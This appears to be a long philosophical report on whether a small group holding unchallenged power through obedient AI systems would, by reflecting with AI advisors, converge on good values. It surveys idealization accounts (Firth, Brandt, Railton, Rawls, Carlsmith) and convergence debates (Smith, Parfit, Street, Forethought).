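# Whether a small ruling group reflecting with AI advisors would converge on good values

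## The question and the argument for optimism

Suppose five people control AI systems that are more capable than any human and do what the five tell them to do. No state, army or company can challenge the group. Its members do not age, so they don't need to arrange a succession and can leave a decision open for centuries. They can ask the AI systems about anything, including whether what they want is worth wanting. What happens to everyone else then depends mostly on what these five people want and whether that changes.

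Some philosophers and writers on AI think the ruling group's values would probably improve, because most people would reach broadly good values through reflection if they had enough time and good enough advice. Others expect the group to use the same time and advice to get more of what its members wanted from the start.

In this report, a *ruling group* is one person or a few people who hold secure, unchallenged power through AI systems that obey them. An *AI advisor* is an AI system, more capable than any human, that informs and counsels the group. *Idealized reflection* is the process by which people would revise their values under better conditions, such as more information, more time or fewer contradictions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there,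 but it is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B, so in a fair sense B is what the real Fred wants. Idealizing values is harder, and procedures for doing it differ in what people learn first and when they may stop. *Convergence* means that people who start with different values arrive at the same or nearly the same ones after reflection. *Lock-in* is a decision or state of affairs that later people, including the rulers, can no longer reverse.

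### What would count as good

"Good values" can mean at least three things here, and a ruling group could pass on one reading and fail on another.

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If they are right, the rulers' values are good to the extent that they match those truths. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, but they can still ask whether the person judging the rulers' values would endorse them after reflecting well. Reflection matters because first reactions are a poor test. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800 and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But different judges could still reach different verdicts after reflecting well, and on the anti-realist view there is no further fact about which verdict is right.

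The remaining standard is the approval of those who live under the rulers. It needs no theory of moral truth, and a poll could in principle measure it. But rulers with this much technology can choose whom they rule. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, describes how people may one day design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy their servitude. Such minds would approve of their rulers, but the arrangement might still be wrong.

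The answer also depends on whether a good future means a decent one or a near-best one. In a decent future, people are healthy and prosperous, nobody torments them, and they have some say over their own lives. A near-best future captures most of the value that anyone could have achieved. Forethought gives a reason to keep the two separate. If two people with different moral views each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, both would start with curing the easy diseases and ending extreme poverty, and their lists might agree for many items. Eventually the lists would diverge, and the best future on one view would rule out the best future on the other.

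Rulers could make every living human rich but never settle any galaxy beyond the Milky Way. Many people would call that a great success, but a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, would say the rulers had missed nearly all the value they could have created.

MacAskill's estimates give a rough sense of how demanding the higher threshold is. In an earlier book he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it between 5% and 10%, which he considers a substantial move towards optimism. These estimates cover all the ways the future might go, with or without a ruling group.

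### Where the question comes from

Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligent AI should do if someone managed to build one that reliably pursued its goal. He distrusted any list of moral principles the programmers might write, because the list could be wrong and impossible to correct later. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up longer together. The AI should act where those wishes agree and otherwise leave options open.

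Optimists about ruling groups can borrow this method, but Yudkowsky designed it to extrapolate everyone. He wrote that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he dismissed the view of an imaginary Dennis who thinks it only fair that Dennis should own the world. He also warned against extrapolating the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, because living among other people is part of what makes us nicer. Five rulers with no equals outside their group would be close to that kind of isolation.

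He offered no guarantee even with all of humankind included. He called it "a real possibility" that only 20% of people are nice, or would become so on reflection, and that the rest would vote for rules that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome before it took effect and approve or reject it.

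The next proposal also had the whole of humanity in view. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a *long reflection*, a period in which a civilisation safe from catastrophe works out what is of value before it does anything irreversible with the universe. Suggested lengths vary a good deal. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* has tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view of the idea is plain from the title of *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, quotes MacAskill on the order of events: first bring the risk of extinction down to almost nothing, then build a society that reflects as much as possible and keeps as many options open as possible. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with that much time would converge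 on the correct moral view, "if there is some correct moral view", as *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes him. He has since come to treat the long reflection as one candidate among several for a good staging post, which he calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*

Both proposals rely on a great many people arguing with one another. A version without them emerged in August 2025, largely by accident. MacAskill and Moorhouse had been circulating drafts on whether people with power would come to understand what is good and be moved to promote it. If this happens under the right conditions, then a dictator could also be expected to work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in getting it. Forethought reports that "a surprising number of readers" believed this, though the report itself rejects it.

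In 2026 two writers publicly debated the case of a single ruler, after about ten rounds of privately revising their statements in response to each other. One was guardedly optimistic and put the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90% to 99%, partly because he thinks secure power improves people, though he stressed that his guesses were unreliable. His opponent answered that people have usually fared worse under less accountable rulers, and that rulers who have always wanted yes-men will now want a yes-man AI. They were partly addressing different questions, because the optimist was comparing one ruler with a world in which very many people have AI capable of building new weapons, and he thought one ruler was less dangerous. Both wanted to avoid having a single ruler if possible.

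### Six steps

Spelled out, the optimistic case runs like this:

1. The rulers choose to reflect on their values.
2. The procedure they use does more than hand back the commitments they began with.
3. Sound reflection leads from where they start to good values.
4. Those values are impartial, giving weight to everyone's interests without favouring the rulers' own.
5. The rulers act on them.
6. All this happens before they do anything that nobody can undo.

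The first step relies mostly on the ruler having a long time in which to ask AI to help him reflect. Asking would take almost no effort, and with AI of this kind each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. If the chance that he asks on any given day is *p*, the chance that he has asked at least once after *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A daily chance of one in ten thousand therefore comes to about 97% over a century.

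This argument is weak because *p* may not stay constant. The ruler could first ask for something that ends his interest in reflection, such as a change to his own mind or an amusement he never tires of. If the daily chance of that is *q*, and both chances are small, the probability that reflection comes first is about *p*/(*p* + *q*). If *q* is nine times as large as *p*, that probability is about 10%, and more time does not raise it.

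A ruler who does ask may still ask for the wrong kind of reflection. Constrained reflection refines a person's starting commitments but never overturns them, while open-ended reflection can overturn any of them. Forethought compares constrained reflection to the way politicians pick advisors who broadly share their outlook to help carry it out, and seldom hire anyone to tell them it is mistaken. The extreme case is *ratification*, in which the ruler chooses or steers the procedure so that it returns the views he started with. Optimists reply that a secure ruler has little to gain by fooling himself. They add that ordinary self-deception is unconscious, whereas a ruler who wants flattery from an honest AI has to order it and will remember doing so.

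There is a respectable argument that sound reflection leads to good values. Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. AI advisors should be good at resolving both kinds. They may also be better than humans at ethics itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, speculated that the human brain is badly suited to philosophy and that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. But correcting mistakes produces agreement only where mistakes caused the disagreement. Two people who have different basic values, or who weigh intuition against theory differently, could both reason flawlessly and still reach different conclusions.

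The argument needs a separate step for impartiality because a ruler could be right about what makes a life go well and still care only about his own life. Some people hold rational egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself or herself, even after reflection. An egoist with perfect advice would become very good at serving himself. The optimist needs some reason to think that reflection weakens self-preference, or that a ruler who owns everything runs out of things to want for himself.

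The ruler must also act on what he concludes. Forethought draws on a distinction between two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to help the poor and believes this is best, but would continue even if she learned that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best, and changes course when she learns what that is. Only the second kind of desire lets a new moral conclusion govern what a ruler does, and it seems to be rare. The report gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after long and earnest reflection, you would spend the money on strangers. Few people would change their plans. On one view of moral judgement, believing that an act is wrong gives a person some motive not to do it. This seems to support the optimist, but it would also give a ruler who suspects what he will conclude a reason to stop reflecting.

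Timing is the most awkward of the six, since long-reflection proposals put security first and reflection second. *Long reflection* objects that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions on matters such as space colonization and global governance. The problem is worse for a ruling group, because making its power permanently secure is already an enormous decision about how the world is governed, and the five make it with the values they hold before reflecting.

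The argument needs all six of its steps to hold, so modest doubts add up quickly. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole argument has about a 26% chance. At 90% each, the chance is 53%, and reaching 90% overall requires more than 98% at every step. Treating the six steps as independent would give too low a figure, because a ruler humble enough to choose open-ended reflection is also more likely to follow where it leads. Even so, confidence in the conclusion requires near-certainty about each step.

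That arithmetic applies to the near-best future, but a decent one is easier to reach. Rulers who never reflected, but who wished other people a little more good than ill, could tell their AI to make everyone's life better and then forget about it, without giving up anything they would notice. Much of the optimism in the 2026 debate relies on this possibility, which gives little reason to hope for a near-best future.

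A large society also needs a smaller share of its members to aim at the good than a small ruling group does. Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a mostly great future is for a minority to come to aim at the good and bargain with everyone else, each side giving up what it cares about less. That minority could hold as little as a millionth of all power. If eight billion people held equal power, that would be 8,000 people. If five people held all the power, at least one of them would have to aim at the good and would still need to strike a bargain with the other four.

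## What idealized reflection means

A ruler who orders his AI to work out what he would value after ideal reflection also has to specify what counts as ideal. Philosophers have described ideal reflection in several ways, usually to explain what makes something right or what makes something good for a particular person. These descriptions lead to different conclusions about what the same ruler would value.

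Suppose a member of the ruling group is a sincere nationalist who dislikes a minority in his country. Some of the dislike comes from his false belief that the minority commits most of the country's crime. He also contradicts himself, because he believes nobody deserves punishment for what a neighbour did but supports fining whole minority villages. He has never known a member of the minority well, so he can't picture what his policies do to them. He may also have a more basic desire for the country to belong to people like himself, and he might still want that if he knew every fact.

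### Five accounts and one nationalist

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say how any *ideal observer* would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, is calm and consistent, and has no stake in the matter, but is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because including them would have made the definition circular. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

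An ideal observer would probably condemn the village fines. But Firth defined the observer as having no special attachment to the ruler's nation. The ruler therefore learns what someone without his nationalism would approve of, which may differ from what he would approve of himself, however long he reflected. So he could accept Firth's account and still ask why he should care what the observer approves of.

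Ben-Moshe prefers an older, more modest version drawn from Adam Smith. People judge others, find others judging them, and gradually learn to imagine how a fair and informed bystander would see their conduct. They care about the bystander's opinion because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it. A ruler who wants to deserve praise therefore has a reason to heed it. However, Ben-Moshe distinguishes a bystander who applies a society's standards fairly from one who can judge the standards themselves. Slaveholders could carefully weigh the interests of "all concerned" while counting only other slaveholders. The nationalist could likewise be fair only to his own people.

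Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a process closer to therapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at times when they can affect what he wants. Brandt called this *cognitive psychotherapy*, and he called a desire rational if it would survive the process. Nobody has to argue that the desire is wrong. If the ruler's dislike grew out of a few frightening stories, repeated exposure to the ordinary lives that the stories left out might wear it away. But if he learned it so early that facts no longer affect it, Brandt would have to call it rational.

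Brandt counted only facts available in the person's own time. The philosopher Don Loeb objected that this makes a person's good depend too much on the science of the day, according to Gwern's survey of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*. An AI advisor would make many more facts available, so this limit would matter less.

In Peter Railton's account, which Loeb (1995) quotes, a fully informed version of a person advises his actual self. On this view, something is good for a person if he would want himself to want it when looking at his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The advisor need not want the same things for himself. For example, a fully informed ruler would not need lessons in the minority's language, but he might want his uninformed self to take them.

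Railton's account is about what is good for the ruler, so the minority's interests count only if he cares about them or they affect his life. His informed self might tell him to give up his hatred because it makes him miserable, or to keep it because it gives him friends and a purpose. Railton also thought that new information can engage a person only if something already in him responds to it. So a ruler with no sympathy at all would not be moved even by vivid knowledge of the minority's suffering.

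John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium* starts from moral judgements instead of desires. A person compares his judgements about particular cases with his general principles and revises whichever he is less willing to keep, until they fit together. Rawls set aside judgements that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. This would exclude much of what any ruler thinks about his own power. The nationalist would have to resolve the contradiction over the fines, which he could do by abolishing them or by deciding that collective punishment is acceptable after all. If nationalism is one of his firmest convictions, he may keep it and only become more consistent in applying it.

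Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would extrapolate the minority's wishes along with the ruler's, and would not act on the ruler's dislike of the minority while their wishes opposed it. If the AI extrapolates only the ruler, the minority loses that protection, and the result depends largely on the kind of person he wishes he were. The extrapolated ruler would have less of whatever he is ashamed of, which could be his bitterness or his occasional pity.

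Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) describes another mistake that extrapolation could correct. Bob has rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to morality, but it still affects his judgement about abortion without his noticing. A ruler who thinks he has outgrown his father's prejudices could be wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky also suggests that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if he would take a pill to stop being a psychopath once he was fully informed. One could ask whether the nationalist would take a pill to end his dislike.

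The accounts differ in which of his mistakes they correct:

| Account | False beliefs | Inconsistency | Lack of vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | Yes, if the evidence is available | Only if noticing it changes a desire | Yes |
| Railton's informed advisor | Yes | Errors of reasoning, but perhaps not conflicts between basic desires | Yes |
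| Rawls's reflective equilibrium | Only if the person also learns the facts | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Extrapolated volition of one ruler | Yes | Largely, but the result depends on who he wishes he were | Probably, as part of knowing more |

The ruler could undergo all of these corrections and still keep his basic wish that the country belong to people like him. Firth's observer lacks that wish only because the observer is a different person from the ruler.

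### Why a better-informed self should have the last word

The nationalist might agree that he would feel differently if he knew more, but deny that this gives him any reason to change now. A moral realist can easily reply that better reflection is more likely to discover what is truly good. An anti-realist who thinks a person's own attitudes make things valuable for him can't give this reply.

In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch explains the difficulty using the example of a watch. We replace a weak battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could never make the watch wrong. Enoch argues that an anti-realist who thinks our attitudes determine what is valuable has no independent truth for improved attitudes to track, and so no obvious reason to prefer them to people's existing attitudes.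 Preferring them because they give more plausible answers is ad hoc, since it adjusts the theory to give the answers we wanted.

David Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. For example, a woman might desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Sobel compares giving people better information to running a careful ice cream tasting. The testers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours so that each person finds out what each flavour is really like. They don't need to decide first which flavour ought to win.

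Sobel's reply works well against part of the ruler's nationalism. The ruler wants the minority gone and imagines a country at peace with itself. If expelling them would actually leave hospitals without staff and neighbours informing on one another, he does not want the country he would get. But if he pictured that country accurately and still wanted it, Sobel's argument would give no reason to overrule him. It justifies requiring that he be informed and imagine the outcome vividly, but not that he also be sympathetic or impartial.

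Enoch rejected the defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. As Sobel points out, Enoch's original argument did leave anti-realists one reply, which is that they are proposing a better way to think about value, not describing how people already think about it. Anti-realists can consistently recommend idealized reflection on those terms, but a ruler could reject the recommendation without being inconsistent.

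### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the most popular kind of idealization, which defines a person's good by what he would prefer if he were fully informed, is unworkable. The fully informed version of the person would need to know what each of his possible lives would be like, and a description may not convey that. He could live the lives one after another, but the earlier lives would change how the later ones felt. For example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as a first kiss.

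The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But the judgements made during different lives may conflict, and it is unclear how to combine them. Sobel argues more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations removed by full information help shape how we value things.

The same problem arises if the ruler tries to learn what life is like for the minority. A mother who hears police on the stairs is afraid partly because she can't make them leave. A ruler who experienced that moment while remembering that he commands the police would not feel her fear. If he forgot who he was, he would feel it, but someone would then have to decide how much that experience should count once his memory returned.

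Gwern's survey answers that the argument sets too high a standard by requiring an advisor who never makes a mistake. Rough comparisons are often enough. One reader of the survey compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by baboons. Nobody needs complete information to see whose day was better. Another reader accepts that informed versions of a person might disagree about some pairs of lives, and thinks that neither life in such a pair has to be better. These are good replies for a ruler deciding whether to stop persecuting people, but they help less if he is choosing the better of two very good futures.

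Connie Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a different objection. People imagine a "birds-eye point of view" from which they could compare all their possible lives, but Rosati doubts that someone with that view would still be a good guide for the person without it. Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of the paper explains why, using the example of a woman whose bluntness hurts her friends. Her idealized advisor must have empathy to understand how it hurts them. If she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover recommends it.

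Rosati also doubts that a single advisor could appreciate every life. Fully appreciating a sympathetic life may require a different personality from fully appreciating an obtuse one. An advisor who could switch between these personalities might have no settled personality on which to base a choice between the lives.

Norlin replies that this only defeats accounts that require *all* the information. An account based on what a person would want if he knew everything he was capable of knowing could survive. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts tie people too closely to their current motives. He argues that the kind of person someone wants to be is one of those motives. The nationalist therefore has a reason to listen to an advisor with more empathy than he has if he wants to be just, but if he only wants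 to be strong, he may reasonably regard the advisor as a stranger.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a fully informed version of himself would have to be something like a god, and he imagines "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to a human. The ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake.

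Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a galaxy-sized mind that began as Joe. By stipulation, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he can't tell from this whether the process would show him something precious or replace him with an alien. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that began as the dog. If not, it is hard to say why the method should have more authority for humans. A ruler's AI could build him an advisor like galaxy Joe, and he would have the same trouble deciding whether to trust it.

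### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith's other objections apply even if the fully informed self remains recognisably human. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person *because* they would value it after a suitable idealization procedure. Someone who holds this view has to say what makes a procedure suitable, and Carlsmith considers three answers.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that suits anyone, whatever their attitudes, because it leaves them with nothing more to learn about the world. But facts alone do not settle conflicts between basic values. The nationalist could know everything about the minority and about himself and still be torn between loyalty and pity. To resolve the conflict, a procedure has to favour something, such as simple principles over strong intuitions, or what he feels when calm over what he feels when angry. Carlsmith asks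 why calm feelings should count for more, and the facts don't settle that question either. Anyone who builds calm or empathy into the procedure has already made a value judgement.

The person's present attitudes could instead settle which way of reflecting to use. The ruler would use whatever way he now trusts, but he may trust several that disagree, or his choice may depend on irrelevant circumstances such as the weather or the last book he read. It is also unclear why his attitudes about reflection should overrule his other attitudes. If he wants his rivals to suffer but wishes he didn't, both are desires, and we need a reason why the second should take priority. And if his present views about reflection were final, he could not be wrong about how to reflect. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant, and a ruler could choose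 one deliberately.

The remaining possibility is to ask which procedure he would choose if he were already idealized. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring that he approve of the procedure after going through it hardly helps, because a person brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

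Adding more checks does not solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and approve each step of his reasoning. A hundred copies could then check their work for a billion years, and the theory gives no rule for when to stop.

Carlsmith thinks reflection can still be useful. A person's possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, yet almost none of them might want to spend their resources on eating bricks, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" has no exact boundary. Different procedures might also turn out to agree. If they don't, he thinks a person can treat idealized selves as advisors and decide how far to follow them. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self.

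The nationalist would be equally free to reject an idealized self who had become kind. If Carlsmith is right, an AI can truthfully tell the ruler that he would give up his dislike after a certain course of reflection, but he is not thereby obliged to give it up.

A more cautious method, raised in discussion of the essay, is for the person to make one small improvement at a time and let each slightly improved self decide on the next. This avoids handing everything over to a mind he can't understand. It works best at the start, when the obvious improvements are things like getting some sleep or removing an immediate danger. Even then, a small step can favour one side of a divided person, and that step will have produced the later selves who judge it.

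### Stating the procedure

The question of what the ruler would value on reflection may therefore have no single answer. If the AI has him experience the minority's lives before he tries to make his principles consistent, he may already care enough about the villagers to abolish the fines when he notices the contradiction over them. If he makes his principles consistent first, he may accept collective punishment because he is confident in his nationalism. When he then experiences the same lives, he may see the suffering as sad but necessary. He learns the same facts in both cases, and neither order is obviously correct.

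A claim that reflection converges can be about procedures or about people. Let *P*(*v*) be the values that procedure *P* produces when it starts from values *v*. Procedures converge for a ruler with values *v* if *P*(*v*) and *Q*(*v*) are nearly the same for all reasonable procedures *P* and *Q*. One can then speak of what that ruler would value on reflection without naming a procedure. People converge under *P* if *P*(*v*) and *P*(*w*) are nearly the same for people who start with different values *v* and *w*. Both claims can be false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

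An optimist about a particular ruling group needs *P*(*v*) to be good for the procedure the rulers actually use and the values they actually have. The optimist therefore has to specify what the rulers will learn and in what order, how they will settle conflicts between their values, and when they will stop reflecting. These details matter much more for reaching a near-best future than a decent one. Many different procedures might lead the nationalist to stop persecuting people, but two procedures that both made him kind could still lead him to build very different worlds.

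## Whether people who reflect well would agree

If everyone who reflected well ended up with the same good values, it would hardly matter who the rulers were. A nationalist might need a thousand years longer than a kinder person, but both would reach those values. Several philosophers have defended roughly this claim, though they differ about what people would come to share.

### Claims of convergence

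Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains one of the most demanding versions of this view. For Smith, a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of him would want him to do it. Fully rational people have no relevant false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and reason correctly, which includes making their desires fit together as a whole. Smith holds that all such people would want the same things to happen in any given situation. On his view, if the nationalist and a villager from the minority were both fully rational, they would agree about the village fines, because neither would still have desires that depended on which of the two they were.

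Smith's main argument is about what moral claims mean. When two people argue over whether an act is right, they talk as if good enough reasons ought to persuade them both, so he concludes that moral talk presupposes that fully rational people would agree. Smith accepts that if this presupposition is false, there are no moral facts of the kind we talk about. Moral arguments do often persuade people, which he takes as evidence that fully rational people would agree, but so far this evidence comes only from ordinary arguments between people who have much in common.

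Derek Parfit wrote about whether people's beliefs, rather than their desires, would converge. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote, "We cannot yet predict whether, as in Mathematics, we will all reach agreement" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He was more definite in *On What Matters* (2011), where he thought people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

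In much of the book, Parfit tries to show that three moral theories agree in this way. Rule consequentialists look for the rules that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally choose, and contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit revises each theory and argues that the revised versions support the same principles. According to another review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought the three groups were reaching the same truths from different directions.

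Even if Parfit was right, that gives little reason to expect a ruler to converge on good values. An egoist or a nationalist doesn't start from any of these theories, all of which give some weight to everyone. The theories are also mostly about which acts are wrong, and many different ways of settling a galaxy might break none of the principles they share. Parfit did not find similar agreement about the foundations of ethics. According to the same review, he thought that nothing would matter unless rival accounts of what morality is were fundamentally mistaken. He later decided that he was closer to two of his opponents, Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard, than he had believed. That is some evidence for convergence, although all three men had trained in the same philosophical tradition.

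Parfit's condition about distorting influences is especially important for a ruling group. Self-interest is a standard example, since people who benefit from an arrangement are quick to find it fair. A ruler who owns everything benefits from nearly every arrangement he would have to judge, including his own rule. If absolute power distorts judgement, Parfit's claim does not cover the conclusions rulers would reach while they hold it. The AI could simulate how the nationalist ruler would have reflected as one of his own subjects, but he would still be in power when he decided whether to accept the result.

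Secure power might remove other distortions. Forethought points out that people now have strong reasons to conform to the moral views around them, because they can lose friends and business if they dissent. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that members should give up polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Nobody could put such pressure on the five rulers. But the pressure to conform also produces some of the agreement we see, so people who no longer felt it might disagree more.

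History is the other main source of evidence. Slavery, torture and conquest once had respectable defenders almost everywhere, and now they have few. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have become more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually recognised this. He is answering sceptics who think genes and culture shape our moral beliefs without regard to any moral truth, and he argues that they can't explain why the liberal trend is so widespread.

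Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the historical record makes more sense if there are no independent moral truths. Forethought lists several explanations for the convergence that don't require such truths. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win the largest wars. Perhaps they help post-industrial economies do well, or perhaps countries adopt one another's standards to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these causes would affect rulers who have no rivals and whose AI systems do all the work.

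It is also hard to judge the direction of history from inside it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see the glints on the water form a line that points at them. Similarly, people with modern values tend to see history as leading up to their own values.

Even if Huemer is right, moral truth influenced societies through millions of people over centuries, often because the people who suffered protested. Forethought notes that victims can't always protest. People slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or strike. Human subjects might not be able to either under a ruling group with total control.

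### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only basic aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He can vividly imagine what torture feels like, which is why he orders it. He already knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning, so removing false beliefs and contradictions would not change him.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Caligula and similar characters. The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational, but Street argues that whether it is irrational depends on details the example leaves out. If the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting his choice, his Monday self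 and his Tuesday self are in conflict. If he is still indifferent when Tuesday arrives, he is very strange, but it is hard to say what mistake he is making. A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), argues that the man can be understood in a third way.

Street is a constructivist. Constructivists think that claims about what we ought to do are true because of our practical commitments as agents (Schwartz and Velasco 2019). On Street's version, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the values he already holds. This seems to imply that Caligula has reason to torture people, and many philosophers think that refutes the theory. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street answers by separating moral reasons from reasons overall. We can still call Caligula immoral, but we can't say he has an overriding reason to stop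 that he has failed to notice.

A defender of convergence could reply that Caligula must be making an error. Some followers of Kant have tried to show that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, also value other people. If such an argument worked, an AI advisor could present it to any ruler, who would find it as hard to reject as a proof in arithmetic. So far no version has persuaded most philosophers. Smith could define "fully rational" to exclude Caligula, but then his claim would be true only by definition.

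A realist such as Parfit can grant that Caligula is consistent and still say he is wrong, because he doesn't see that anyone's suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it. But if Caligula can't see this, more reflection of the same kind won't help him, and a ruler like him would stay wrong.

A more promising reply is that real people are not like Caligula. Cruel rulers usually love somebody, want to be admired and resent cruelty when they are its victims, so they already have attitudes that reflection could build on. This answers most of the worry about whether the future would be decent, though one Caligula in a group of five would be enough to ruin it. It also leaves open how a divided person would resolve the conflict. A tyrant who loves his own daughter could come to care about other people's daughters, or he could decide that his love for her is a weakness. And two rulers could both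 be far kinder than Caligula and still want very different futures.

### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

Forethought argues that most people are unlikely to converge on good values and act on them, whether or not moral realism is true.

If it is true, what is right may be far from what people want. Forethought expects that the correct view would strike most people as weird and even alien. People who reflected well might all come to believe it and still not act on it, depending on how moral beliefs are connected to motivation.

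*Internalists* think that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, while *externalists* think a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no more reluctant to steal. Suppose the AI can tell a ruler whether he ought to give up his palaces for the sake of billions of digital minds. If internalism is true, a "yes" would make him want to give up something he loves, so he may prefer not to ask. Forethought suggests that people may dislike lectures about charity for the same reason. If externalism is true, he can safely ask, agree that he ought to give up the palaces, and keep them, just as many people agree that they should give more to charity and don't.

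The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do, even for a moral realist. On this view, a ruler who knew every moral fact would still have to decide whether to act on that knowledge.

Two parts of the realist side of Forethought's argument are weaker than the rest. Forethought is guessing that the moral truth is alien, and if Huemer is right, it is something like liberalism, which many people already find attractive. A ruler also can't avoid a conclusion he doesn't see coming, and a question that looked harmless might lead him to an unwelcome one. But internalism guarantees only some motivation to act on a moral belief, and a slight reluctance to keep a palace may not be enough to make anyone leave it. The answer is also hard to explain, because an argument that would persuade the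 ruler after a million years of thought may mean nothing to him today. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

If there are no independent moral truths, what is good by a ruler's standards depends on what he wants, or would want after reflection, so he is much more likely to be motivated by it. But there is much less reason to think that reflection would lead different people to the same values. Even people who want the same kind of thing can conflict. If two people are starving and there is only enough food for one, each wants to be the one who eats.

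Many questions also stay open after people have corrected their mistakes. Forethought calls these *free parameters*. Suppose two of the five rulers become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering. They now agree on far more than most people do, but they still have to decide what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had. Parfit observed that the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If there is no fact about which experiences are best, Forethought thinks the two rulers would agree only if they happened to pick the same answer from an astronomical number of possibilities. They would also have to make similar choices about how to reflect, such as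 how much weight to give to simple theories.

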